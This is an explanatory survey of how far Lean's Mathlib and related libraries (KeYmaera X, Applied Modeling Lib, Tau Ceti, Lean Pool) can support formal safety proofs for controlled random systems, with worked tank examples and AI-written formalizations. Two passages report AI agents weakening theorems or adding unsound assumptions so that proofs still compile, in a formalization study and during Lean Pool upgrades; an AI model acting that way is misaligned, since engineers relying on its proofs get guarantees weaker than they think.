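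The process finds mistakes in the original papers, though none that Garg has found was fatal. One formula appears to be missing a factor of 2, and another theorem needed its probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1. He estimates that computing for the first 13 papers, with about five more in progress, cost roughly $16,000 at list prices, though a subscription covered it. A control research group could afford to try this, but a safety case would need far more human review than these papers have had.

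Garg's project is one of two that began under the name EconCSLib. In the other, by Xiaohui Bei and colleagues, experts write the main definitions and use AI mostly for the proofs. Garg hopes to import definitions from it, so that people would write the parts that readers have to trust and his agent would write the proofs.

### Control: KeYmaera X

André Platzer and his colleagues built KeYmaera X for hybrid systems. It has no general library of mathematics for users to learn. Its logic, differential dynamic logic, lets users write a controller and its surroundings as one short program. Such a program can assign a value, pick an arbitrary value, test a condition, follow a differential equation, choose between branches or repeat (*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, 2026).

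Consider a tank whose deviation from its target is x degrees, with a net heating effect u:

( u := \*; ?(−0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5); t := 0; {x′ = −0.1x + u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1} )\*

The program picks any u between −0.5 and 0.5, lets the tank evolve for up to a minute, and repeats this any number of times. The safety claim is that if x starts between −5 and 5, it is still in that range after every possible run. Since the evolution can stop at any moment, the claim also covers the times between decisions.

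To prove it, let e = 5 − x be the distance to the upper limit. Then

e′ = 0.1x − u = 0.5 − 0.1e − u ≥ −0.1e,

because u is at most 0.5. So e never falls faster than a tenth of its own size per minute. It can shrink towards zero but can't become negative. The same argument works at the lower limit. KeYmaera X has rules for this kind of reasoning about differential equations, and what remains is an inequality between polynomials, which a program can decide automatically. The engineer never has to learn Mathlib's definition of the derivative, and the guarantee has no time limit.

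The logic can't express the earlier bound of 0.08 on the tank's probability of failure, because its arbitrary choice gives no probabilities. If a modeller allows any disturbance, the tank can jump 10 degrees at once and no safety proof is possible. If she caps the disturbance, she can prove that the tank never fails, but she can't say that large jumps are possible but rare. Platzer proposed a stochastic version of the logic in 2011, but the grammar that KeYmaera X users work with has no construct for probability. Each variable is also a single real number, so it can't hold a large tank's whole temperature profile.

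Arithmetic is another limit, because deciding polynomial inequalities can become extremely slow as variables are added. This usually rules out large neural networks as controllers. KeYmaera X also passes these inequalities to outside programs such as Wolfram Engine and Z3, whose answers users have to trust. Lean-SMT avoids the need for that trust by requiring the solver to supply a proof.

The best-known work in this line concerns ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of possible collisions. In 2015 a team including Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and Platzer used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove when ACAS X's advice is safe. A near collision is usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

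In a simplified version, two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute while the other aircraft stays level. If the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, she reaches that speed in about 3 seconds and climbs 39 feet in that time. After about 5.6 seconds in total, she is 100 feet above the other aircraft. So the advice is safe if she begins to follow it at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be higher, so one proof covers every pilot who complies. Arbitrary choice suits this problem well because nobody has to estimate how pilots behave.

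The team then compared their theorem with the advice in an actual version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. Engineers could investigate each one, so the proof was useful before anyone had certified the whole system. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the pilot and the other aircraft move. ACAS X's designers had used a probabilistic model to choose its advice, and the proof did not establish how often the assumptions behind the guarantee would hold in flight.

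Researchers still use the approach. The Autoware study models a self-driving vehicle that follows a list of waypoints, and combines proofs about the model with monitoring of the real software as it runs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses proofs that relate one version of a model to another, which could save engineers some work when a design changes.

Language models can help with the hard step, which is to find an invariant. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) includes a proof for what appears to be a chemical reaction that must not overheat. Two reagents, A and B, react and release heat. The invariant considers whichever reagent will run out first. If that is A, it requires

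Temp + (kT/kA) · A ≤ Tmax,

where kT/kA is the heat released per unit of A. The present temperature plus all the heat still to come must stay within the limit. An engineer can see at once why this works, which is an advantage over a certificate that only a computer can read.

### General theory and the flow back to Mathlib

How much new general theory a field needs depends mainly on how much continuous probability it uses. CSLib needed little new theory for its early work. Henson and Montesi reused an existing Mathlib file almost unchanged to record the types of variables in a program, and added mostly notation. Applied Modeling Lib's three most general layers (probability, mathematics and optimization) come to about 272,000 lines. Garg's agent had to prove facts about normal distributions and continuous-time Markov chains that he expects may one day be in a standard library. Papers on surge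 pricing and college admissions took more than 100,000 lines each, much of it for equations that hold only up to events of probability zero. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which formalizes 20 papers on optimization, reports that the background theory is often missing from Mathlib or is stated in a form that doesn't match the papers.

Garg describes his AI-written code as bloated, so line counts from such code exaggerate the shortage. The pattern is still a bad sign for proofs about power grids, which need random processes in continuous time. KeYmaera X's users avoided most of this work because the logic's designers had built the theory of differential equations into its rules, which was possible for a narrow kind of claim.

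Little of the new theory has gone back to Mathlib. Henson reported that he had sent Mathlib a couple of small contributions from CSLib, and that one contribution to Mathlib had moved to CSLib. He expects the core results to stay in CSLib. Physlib's README places Mathlib upstream and describes no regular process for sending results back to it. Garg thinks unclear definitions probably prevent human-curated libraries from absorbing AI-written ones. A theorem in KeYmaera X can't go into Mathlib directly because KeYmaera X uses a different logic.

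Suppose a grid engineer wants to model power stations that fail at random times. The standard tool is the Poisson process, which Applied Modeling Lib defines. She can import that library and check its definitions herself, or write her own and add to the duplication that worried Meiburg. Someone could clean up the definition and submit it to Mathlib, which would help everyone, but the work is slow and Garg's project doesn't reward it. The domain libraries have few users so far, so their definitions have had little testing through reuse. The *Physlib* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists two packages that depend on Physlib, one of them an AI-written library.

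Of these four projects, only the KeYmaera line has produced safety theorems about physical systems. The comparison is a little unfair to the Lean libraries, which are younger and had other aims. Still, the collision-avoidance proof shows that engineers can get useful guarantees from a small, specialized system when worst-case assumptions are reasonable. They need a general library much more when a safety specification quantifies the probability of harm, as Dalrymple and colleagues want.

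An engineer may eventually be able to use both. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites dLean, a project by Enes and Prebet that brings differential dynamic logic into Lean. There, the logic's rules can be theorems that the kernel checks, and a user can turn to Mathlib for whatever the logic can't express. To prove the tank's 0.08 bound this way, someone would still have to add probability to the logic and prove the new rules sound, which would require the same theory of controlled random systems that nobody has yet built for Mathlib.

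## The case that general libraries will expand, and what they cover now

Garg's AI agent had to prove its own facts about normal distributions and random processes before it could formalize papers that use them. Optimists about general libraries expect Mathlib to keep growing until this kind of work is unnecessary and a safety engineer has to write only the facts about her own system, and perhaps a little control theory.

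### One body of mathematics

Applied mathematics shares most of its foundations with pure mathematics. The tank's proof used the same definition of conditional expectation that statisticians and financial mathematicians use. The theory of linear controllers is largely matrix algebra. The equation for heat in a metal jacket uses the same derivatives and integrals that geometers use for curved surfaces. When a pure mathematician adds a theorem to one of these shared parts, engineers can use it too. This is the optimists' main argument, and it explains why people who never thought about safety proofs have already formalized nearly everything that the simple tank needs.

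A single library also saves its users from reconciling definitions. Fabian Immler and Yong Kiam Tan, who formalized a theorem about dynamical systems in Isabelle, reported that combining large libraries developed by different people was a major challenge. Mathlib's contributors try to prevent this problem. In July 2025 a project on Brownian motion began submitting its code to Mathlib, and Degenne (2025) logged the submissions in *Mathlib PRs*. The first, on the number of balls needed to cover a space, was on hold because another contributor had an older submission with similar definitions. This delayed the project's code but should leave Mathlib with one definition instead of two.

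Lean FRO cites Mathlib's breadth, which runs from algebra and analysis to dynamics and probability, to support its claim about AI safety. Lean FRO's industrial examples are narrower. Besides SampCert, they are zero-knowledge circuits, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, and Cairo, a programming language from StarkWare. None involves a physical system that changes over time, so they are weak evidence that Mathlib is ready for power grids.

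Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, made a more modest claim in a 2024 online debate. He argued that every branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules, and that many of these fields are working to express them in proof assistants such as Lean. He wrote that Mathlib had most of an undergraduate curriculum and was "beginning to include probability theory, physics, and other disciplines". He was right about probability, but most of the physics has gone into Physlib. His remark fits a version of the optimists' view in which Mathlib supplies the general mathematics and applied fields build on it.

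### How fast Mathlib grows

The table shows Mathlib's size at four dates. The 2021 figures come from Floris van Doorn's *Formalizing mathematics in Lean* (2021), and the 2025 line count comes from van Doorn's *2 million* (2025). The other 2025 figures come from Degenne and Rothgang's slides, *Lean for PDEs*, and the 2026 figures come from Buzzard and Rothgang.

| Date | Lines | Theorems | Contributors |
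|---|---|---|---|
| late 2019 | 140,000 | | 73 |
| November 2021 | 440,000 | | over 180 |
| autumn 2025 | 2.0 million | 230,000 | 650 |
| 2026 | 2.3 million | 285,000 | 770 |

The counts for 2019 and 2021 leave out comments, which made up another 100,000 lines in 2021. The 2025 count includes comments and blank lines, and Buzzard had heard there were more than 300,000 blank lines. On a like-for-like basis, Mathlib tripled in the two years to November 2021 and took about four more years to triple again. It has grown by very roughly 300,000 lines a year since 2021. In the past year the number of theorems grew by 24%, faster than the number of lines, and the number of contributors grew by 18%. The number of maintainers rose only from 26 to 28.

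Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers who advises the Lean FRO, doubts that this is fast enough. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, writes that he can't yet state most of the theorems that interest him in Lean, let alone prove them. He supposes that research mathematics grows exponentially at a rate δ and formal libraries at a rate ε. If research starts at size M and the library at size L, the share of mathematics that is in the library after t years is

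(L/M) · e^((ε − δ)t).

Kontorovich believes that δ is currently larger than ε, so this share would shrink towards zero and formalization would never catch up. He proposes raising ε by having AI systems translate existing proofs into Lean.

He doesn't measure either rate, and the figures above make the inequality doubtful. If ε is 24% a year, a larger δ would mean that the research literature doubles about every three years, which seems too fast for work that people write themselves. But mathematicians surely publish far more theorems each year than Mathlib's contributors formalize, so the library could fall further behind in absolute terms for decades even while growing faster in percentage terms.

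It isn't clear that Mathlib is growing exponentially. Kontorovich wants the library to reach 10 million lines, then 100 million, while Lean still responds within seconds. If Mathlib keeps adding 300,000 lines a year, the first target is about 25 years away and the second more than three centuries. If its length grows by 24% a year, the targets are about 7 and 18 years away.

A safety engineer can worry less about δ than Kontorovich does, because most of the theory she needs is old. Lyapunov published his theory of stability in the 1890s and Itô developed his calculus in the 1940s. Few new results are added to this theory, so a library that keeps expanding could eventually cover it. She mainly cares whether contributors will formalize those particular results soon, and she can't predict that from an average growth rate. The history of probability theory in Mathlib is more informative, since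 probability is the applied subject that is most developed there.

### How probability theory entered Mathlib

In September 2021 Patrick Massot went through the undergraduate topics that Mathlib still lacked and asked on Zulip who could take them on. Mathlib already had a definition of independence, and a student had started on particular distributions. Rémy Degenne agreed to handle the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem.

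Kexing Ying and Degenne then formalized the theory of discrete-time martingales, the first work on random processes in Lean, according to Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*. The optional stopping theorem, which the tank's proof uses, entered the library in about 2022. In their description of that change, mathlib's *feat(probability/martingale): the optional stopping theorem*, the contributors mention that the theorem is number 62 on a list of 100 used to compare proof assistants. So an engineer can prove the tank's bound today partly because some mathematicians like working through such lists. At around the same time, contributors added probability to the library's public overview, in mathlib's *doc(overview): add probability theory*.

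Degenne and others then rebuilt much of the subject around Markov kernels, which assign a probability distribution to each state. Mathlib uses kernels more heavily than most textbooks do, as Degenne explains in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*. It defines independence for kernels, so that ordinary independence is the case where the kernel ignores its input, and conditional independence is another case. Textbooks treat these as separate definitions with separate theorems. The choice suited Mathlib's emphasis on general definitions, and it also happened to put the basic ingredient of a world model at the centre of the library's probability theory.

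Brownian motion was much harder, because Degenne and colleagues first had to prove that such a process exists. By definition, its paths are continuous and its values at any finite set of times follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, where the covariance between times s and t is the smaller of the two. They began by building these distributions and checking that they are consistent. For example, ignoring minute 2 in the distribution for minutes 1, 2 and 3 must give the distribution for minutes 1 and 3. They also proved the Kolmogorov extension theorem, which shows that any consistent family of this kind comes from a single random process.

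That process isn't yet good enough for a safety proof, because the extension theorem assigns probabilities only to events that depend on countably many times. "The temperature never exceeds 5 degrees" depends on every moment in an interval, so it doesn't have a probability yet. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem solves this by supplying a version of the process with continuous paths. The theorem requires that, for some exponent p, the average of |X(t) − X(s)|ᵖ is at most a constant times |t − s| raised to a power above 1. For Brownian motion and p = 4, this average is 3(t − s)², so the condition holds.

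Two members of the team had started with the extension theorem alone. They later wrote a detailed plan that split the remaining proof into small lemmas, and invited anyone on Zulip to claim one. In June 2025, Degenne (2025, *Status of the project*) noted that Mathlib still lacked normal distributions in several dimensions. The project had reached its goal by 29 July, and Degenne (2025, *Second phase of the project*) reported that some people who had hoped to join were surprised it was already over.

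Moving the results into Mathlib has taken much longer and was still under way in December 2025. By June 2026 Mathlib's documentation included Gaussian processes, the general class to which Brownian motion belongs, and the result that a stochastic process with independent increments and Gaussian marginals is Gaussian. In August 2026 Rothgang still listed Brownian motion among the ongoing projects that use Mathlib. The central limit theorem had a similar delay. In autumn 2025, four years after Degenne volunteered for it, the theorem was in a project separate from Mathlib.

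The Brownian motion team has since turned to stochastic integrals, which add up the effects of noise over time. According to the January slides for *Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026), the goal is to get Itô's formula into Mathlib, and most of the work will be defining the integral. The team chose a general definition that allows the noise to jump. This takes longer than defining the integral for Brownian motion alone, but it would also suit models of power stations that fail without warning.

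Another project reached Itô's formula first by handling only Brownian noise. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026), part of the larger library of mathematical finance, builds on the Brownian motion project and describes itself as the first machine-checked version of Itô's calculus in any proof assistant. According to *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, its integral also satisfies the properties that the Brownian motion project lists for a stochastic integral. This is a good sign for the optimists, because the two developments agree on what a stochastic integral is even though they are in different libraries.

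### Differential equations

Work on differential equations without noise has had a similar history but involved fewer people. Kudryashov (2024), in *What's missing in Mathlib?*, reports that Mathlib gained the uniqueness theorem for ordinary differential equations in January 2020 and the existence theorem in November 2021. Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* now collects the versions of both that most users need.

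Existence theorems can still take some work to apply. Suppose the tank has no noise, so that x′ = −0.105x, and starts 1 degree too warm. In Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem*, the user chooses a distance a, and the theorem guarantees a solution for as long as x can't have moved further than a. Within that distance x changes by at most 0.105(1 + a) degrees a minute, so the guarantee lasts a / (0.105(1 + a)) minutes, which is less than 10 however large a is. To cover 100 minutes, the user has to join many short solutions or notice that an exponential function solves this particular equation.

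Isabelle's library is ahead here. *Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2026) covers global solutions and how they depend on the starting point, and includes verified algorithms that compute regions certain to contain the solution. An engineer could use such an algorithm to prove that a nonlinear system stays within its limits, even if its path has no known formula.

There has been less progress on partial differential equations. In their autumn 2025 slides, Degenne and Rothgang asked whether Mathlib had any technique for proving a property of such an equation, and answered "No." They added that it could, possibly soon. Mathlib had the derivatives needed to state an equation, but not Sobolev spaces, the collections of functions in which analysts usually look for solutions. It also lacked distributions, which are generalized functions that analysts can differentiate even where an ordinary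 function has a corner. After work that began in 2022, contributors had defined distributions by May 2026 and proved that differentiating them is a continuous operation, according to *Spaces of classical distributions and locally convex spaces in Mathlib* (2026).

### What exists now

The table covers the subjects that the harder versions of the tank need. "Separate project" means that the best-documented version is outside Mathlib.

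| Subject | Status | What exists | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time martingales | partial | Definitions for any ordered set of times; main theorems in discrete time | Mathlib documentation; Degenne and Rothgang, autumn 2025 |
| Brownian motion | separate project, moving into Mathlib | Full construction; related general theory already in Mathlib | Degenne and colleagues, December 2025; Rothgang, August 2026 |
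| Stochastic integrals | separate project | Itô's formula for Brownian noise | *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion*, June 2026 |
| Markov processes, discrete time | present | Kernels, and a theorem that joins them into one process | *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, October 2025 |
| Markov processes, continuous time | separate project | Facts about continuous-time chains | Applied Modeling Lib, 2026 |
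| Decision processes | partial | Kernels can express a system under a fixed controller | *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, October 2025 |
| Ordinary differential equations | present | Existence, uniqueness and flows under the usual conditions | Mathlib documentation, June 2026 |
| Partial differential equations | partial | Derivatives, distributions, one Sobolev inequality | Degenne and Rothgang, autumn 2025; *Spaces of classical distributions and locally convex spaces in Mathlib*, May 2026 |
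| Hybrid systems | separate project | A general library written for a study of colliding bodies | *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts*, 2026 |
| Lyapunov theory | separate project | Stability theorems for systems without noise | Doll and Shames, 2026 |
| Convex optimization | separate project | Duality and gradient descent | Applied Modeling Lib, 2026 |
| Sets of probability measures | partial | Measures in Mathlib; a key compactness theorem in a separate project | Degenne and Rothgang, autumn 2025 |

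Some of these entries are a year old, and a few are probably out of date because the library grows so fast. Mathlib may also contain parts of the subjects marked "separate project" under other names, since its contributors often prove a more general theorem than the one an engineer would search for.

Every subject in the table exists in Lean in some form. Mathlib is strongest in the subjects that mathematics departments teach early, and control theory has been developed outside it. Barrier certificates for random systems are not in the table, and even the control library of Doll and Shames lacks them.

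### What this means for the harder tanks

The continuous-time tank follows the equation dX = −0.105 X dt + 0.105 dβ, which seems to call for stochastic integrals. For this equation, however, there is a way round them. Take a Brownian motion β and define

X(t) = 0.9ᵗ · (1 + 0.229 β(r)), where r = 0.81⁻ᵗ − 1.

This process starts at 1 degree and has the same distribution as the solution of the equation. It uses only arithmetic and a Brownian motion, which Degenne and colleagues have constructed. They have also proved that the future changes of a Brownian motion are independent of its past. It follows that for any time s before t,

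E[X(t)² | past up to s] = 0.81ᵗ⁻ˢ X(s)² + 0.0526 (1 − 0.81ᵗ⁻ˢ) ≤ X(s)² + 0.0111 (t − s).

So the certificate x²/25 rises by at most 0.00044 a minute on average, and adding an allowance for future rises turns it into a supermartingale, as before. Mathlib's supermartingale theorems are for discrete times, but an engineer can apply them to the temperature at every half minute, then every quarter minute, and so on. The bound is about 0.084 each time. Because the path is continuous, a tank that goes beyond 5 degrees at any moment also does so at one of these times, if they are close enough together. The bound therefore holds for the whole 100 minutes.

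An experienced Lean user could therefore prove the bound for this tank using only Mathlib and the Brownian motion project. But the formula for X works only because the controller is linear. If the controller reacts more strongly to large deviations, there is usually no such formula. The engineer can still show that a solution exists by treating each path of the noise separately. For a controller f, the difference Y = X − 0.105β satisfies the ordinary equation

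Y′ = f(Y + 0.105β(t)),

and Mathlib's existence theorem allows a right-hand side that changes with time. To bound the average rise of the certificate, she would then normally use Itô's formula, which she can import from the finance library.

A heater that sometimes sticks adds little difficulty in discrete time. The state becomes the temperature paired with whether the heater is stuck, and a single Markov kernel gives the distribution of the next state. In continuous time the heater can stick at any moment, so the proof has to combine random jumps with differential equations. Neither Mathlib nor the finance library's calculus for Brownian noise covers this, and the team working on the general integral hasn't finished.

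Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is easier to handle than the table suggests. The tank's proof already covers a whole set of distributions, and in Lean this only requires the words "for every distribution such that" in the theorem. An engineer who wants to show that some distribution in the set is the worst needs more theory. She could use Prokhorov's theorem, which gives conditions under which a sequence of distributions must have a convergent subsequence. In autumn 2025 that theorem was in the same separate project as the central limit theorem.

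The large tank, whose temperature varies from place to place, is the furthest from what Mathlib can support. Degenne and Rothgang thought it would probably be easy to verify the basic solution of the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads from a single point in an unlimited, uniform material. But a real tank has walls, a heater and a controller. An engineer would have to prove that the resulting equation has a solution, and would want to use Sobolev spaces, which contributors were still building.

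### Delay and lack of interest

The gaps in Mathlib's coverage of Brownian motion, stochastic integrals and partial differential equations look temporary, because people are working on each topic and intend to add their results to the library. The Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute ran its 2025 Lean workshop specifically to help people start contributing to Mathlib's section on partial differential equations (SLMath, 2025). Progress is slow partly because contributors have to build the foundations first. They began with the general theory of the spaces that contain distributions, and took about four years to reach distributions themselves.

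Hybrid systems, decision processes and Lyapunov theory look different. When Schäg asked about control theory in 2023, people estimated the work but no group formed to do it, and the existing results come from people with their own applications. Lyapunov theory is an odd omission, since mathematicians teach it in courses on differential equations. It may be missing because nobody inside Mathlib happened to need it, not because anyone disliked the subject.

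Dynamical systems in general seem to have few enthusiasts among people who formalize mathematics. In their autumn 2025 slides, Degenne and Rothgang asked the audience to guess which of about twenty famous theorems nobody had formalized in any proof assistant. There were five. By August 2026, Rothgang's version of the quiz had only three, and AI agents formalized one of those, Fermat's Last Theorem, the following month. The remaining two, Denjoy's theorem and the Herman–Yoccoz theorem, are both about repeatedly applying a smooth map to a circle. A quiz is weaker evidence than a survey, and these theorems are of little use to engineers, but they belong to the branch of pure mathematics closest to control theory.

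Fixed-point theorems are a more practical example. Kudryashov's 2024 list of gaps included Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria, which economists often use. Garg's AI-written library now has a section of fixed-point theorems because the papers he wanted to formalize needed them.

### Whether growth follows taste

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that Mathlib grows wherever its contributors' interests lead, so its growth is no evidence that its coverage of control theory will grow. Degenne's list of missing results, *Lean projects in probability*, supports this objection. He calls the selection purely subjective and says he chose results that interest him or that he will need. One of them is Jensen's inequality for conditional expectations, which shows, for example, that the square of a martingale tends to rise. An engineer might want this result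 as much as a probabilist, but Degenne chose it for his own interests or needs.

The optimists' best reply is that a library's taste depends on who contributes. Degenne designs learning algorithms, and his interests have brought concentration inequalities, Markov kernels and random processes into Mathlib. Applied researchers can contribute in the same way, and their results don't need to interest a number theorist as long as the underlying general theory does. For example, members of the Brownian motion project found it awkward to reason about random quantities in Mathlib without going back to measures, so they added definitions that let users work with the quantities directly. Those definitions help an engineer reason about "the temperature at minute 10" even if she never uses Brownian motion.

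This reply is convincing for general theory, but it shows how much depends on a few people. Degenne volunteered for the main theorems in 2021, helped add martingales and kernels, co-led the construction of Brownian motion, and is still working on stochastic integrals (Degenne 2026, talk abstract). Without him, Mathlib's probability theory might look much more like its control theory today.

People also continue to start libraries for new fields outside Mathlib. Lean's June 2026 news includes the launch of StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics. Pure mathematicians also do this. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a community library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, whose creator added the core theory within two months with AI's help. Rothgang now advises people who simply want a large library to use Tau Ceti, an AI-generated collection that builds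 on Mathlib, and describes Mathlib's purpose as curating mathematics in general form. Mathlib's maintainers therefore seem unlikely to make it cover every applied field, even if they find more reviewers.

Mathlib will probably gain Brownian motion, stochastic integrals and the basic theory of partial differential equations within a few years, because people are already building them. Control theory could follow if someone who, like Degenne, knows the applied subject is willing to spend years getting it through Mathlib's review. Otherwise, safety engineers will probably have to import it from a separate library and check for themselves that its definitions fit with Mathlib's.

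## Whether AI-written libraries remove the shortage of formalized applied mathematics

During 2026, AI systems became good enough at Lean to be a serious answer to the shortage. An engineer who can't find a theory of controlled random systems in any formal library can now ask an AI system to write one. If that works, much of the argument about Mathlib's culture stops mattering, because anyone can pay for an AI system to formalize control theory, even though few volunteers enjoy the work and nobody earns much credit for it.

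### How much AI systems can now formalize

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. He released it only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The code is 17 million lines long, more than seven times the length of Mathlib.

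Other people confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, which already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

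Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran computer checks that confirmed both versions. The first is about 220 times as long as the second, so line count is a poor guide to how much mathematics AI-written code contains. Kontorovich wanted Mathlib to reach 10 million lines. The first version is longer than that, but it is a single proof, not a library.

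A second result is closer to what engineers need. The Navier–Stokes equations are partial differential equations that describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. An internal AI system produced the proof. The Lean code, which also covers a similar result about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, comes to 641,073 lines. Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, but the kernel checks the Lean proof without relying on the written one.

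In autumn 2025, Degenne and Rothgang knew of no technique in Mathlib for proving a property of a partial differential equation. Less than a year later, an AI system had written tens of thousands of definitions and theorems on the subject outside Mathlib. An engineer with a large heated tank may still find little she can use, because the system's main theorem shows that a solution can fail, and she needs to show that hers exists and stays within limits. Some of the supporting theory could help her, but she would have to find it among 48,626 declarations that the system wrote for a different purpose.

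Not all of this work was produced on request in the way an engineer would want. Torres cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months using his own expertise, while OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. All of these are research results, for which mathematicians had usually settled what the theorem should be, whereas in applied work somebody first has to decide that.

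*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tests AI agents on that kind of work by having them formalize parts of scientific computing software in Lean with different kinds of help. Error messages from Lean mostly helped them fix syntax and find existing theorems. Access to relevant libraries helped them finish individual proofs. Agents improved most when an expert specified in advance how to represent the problem, what to assume, and how the program should relate to the mathematics. Without those instructions, they sometimes changed the numerical meaning of the problem, added unsound assumptions or weakened the theorem. According to the study, agents are good at local proofs once someone has designed the overall structure, but unreliable at designing it themselves.

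For the tank, the expert would have to state that X(t) is a random process, that each disturbance has mean 0 given the past, and that failure means reaching 5 degrees at any time in the 100 minutes. These instructions fit in a paragraph because the tank is simple. A theory of controlled random systems would need many such decisions, all consistent with each other.

### Where AI-written mathematics goes

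AI-written mathematics is useful to other people only if they can find it, import it and still compile it next year. Three projects, one of them only a proposal, differ on who should write, review and repair it.

Tau Ceti is an AI-written library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating. Rothgang recommends it to people who just want a large library. According to its README, people write and approve roadmaps, which are mostly plain-text plans for formalizing an area of mathematics. AI agents write the code, and other agents review it using rubrics that people maintain. Under these rubrics, reviewers should look for definitions that don't capture the intended concept and theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. People can report problems but leave the repairs to AI.

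Tau Ceti aims to cover what a graduate student at a specialist conference would be expected to know, which should include Lyapunov's theory, decision processes and Itô's formula. It follows Mathlib's design decisions, and its agents update it to a recent version of Mathlib as often as every hour. Its organizers will not submit anything to Mathlib themselves, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt any of it. The organizers want code that others can reuse, and they leave the clearest and most general presentation to human-curated libraries. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code.

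Lean Pool is an archive of Lean projects. AI agents find and import finished projects with suitable licences, and people can submit their own. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports 211 projects and 3.2 million lines as of September 2026, compared with 1.46 million lines in Tau Ceti. AI wrote the proofs in 102 projects, people wrote them in 70, and the other 39 are mixed. The projects share one version of Lean and Mathlib but need not share their own definitions, so two of them could define the same kind of random process differently. Ilin, who runs the archive, wrote one page of the paper himself, and AI produced almost all the rest. This is a reason to rely more on the paper's counts, which mostly come from public records, than on its interpretations of them.

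Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed the most permissive arrangement, a repository called "merely true". Software would merge any contribution that compiled without gaps, with no human review, as long as the account belonged to an identifiable person or organization. With each new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that somebody's AI agent would repair and restore it. thequantummilkman admires the proposal but would keep the broken files, with gaps in place of the failed proofs, so that large parts of the library wouldn't regularly disappear. In February 2026 Morrison said they had never launched it.

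Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has formalized, with each formal statement beside the original. DeepMind calls it experimental and warns that people still need to check whether the statements match the papers. An engineer who used one of its theorems would have to do that checking herself.

### What it costs to keep proofs working

Buzzard once asked how an unpolished AI-written library would collapse, if it collapsed at all. Upgrades are an obvious possible cause, since Lean and Mathlib change every month. Lean Pool has the best record of what happens during upgrades. For each upgrade, the table shows how many projects stopped compiling before repairs and how many lines changed in the version the maintainers accepted. "rc" marks a test release.

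| New version of Lean | Projects tested | Projects that failed | Lines added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 25,583 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 5,653 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 11,690 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 5,221 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 5,951 |

At least half of the projects failed in four of the six upgrades. Under the "merely true" rule, the first upgrade would have deleted files from 44 of 59 projects. But the repairs were small. In the last upgrade, the changes came to about one line for every 540 in the archive, and some only tidied projects that already compiled. A workflow assigned each of the 97 failures to an AI agent, and the agents repaired 95. A further round of AI-assisted work fixed the other two, which concerned graphs and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, along with problems that appeared when the repairs were combined.

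These figures are good news for anyone planning a downstream library of control theory. Upgrades used to threaten such libraries because volunteers had to make the repairs in their spare time, but AI agents now do most of that work. How much money and human time this still takes is uncertain, since Ilin recorded neither.

The repairs could weaken safety proofs. To make some projects compile again, agents added stronger assumptions to supporting theorems, including assumptions about measurability, a technical condition that a quantity must meet before one can assign probabilities to it. The repaired theorems are correct, but some apply to fewer cases. Ilin notes that a successful build doesn't establish that every statement means the same before and after an upgrade. If an agent weakened the tank's theorem in this way, the theorem would still compile. An engineer should therefore run Lean's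 comparator tool after every upgrade to check the repaired theorem against a trusted copy of her statement.

She could also avoid upgrades. In the discussion that Buzzard started, Ralf Stephan asked whether a proof loses its validity just because Mathlib has changed. It doesn't, since anyone can rebuild the Riemann hypothesis proof with the 2026 versions of Lean and Mathlib, and the community exported it in a raw form that other kernels can check. Freezing the versions suits a proof that will never change, but it suits a power grid less well, because the engineers who update the grid's model each year would be cut off from new theorems and from colleagues who had upgraded.

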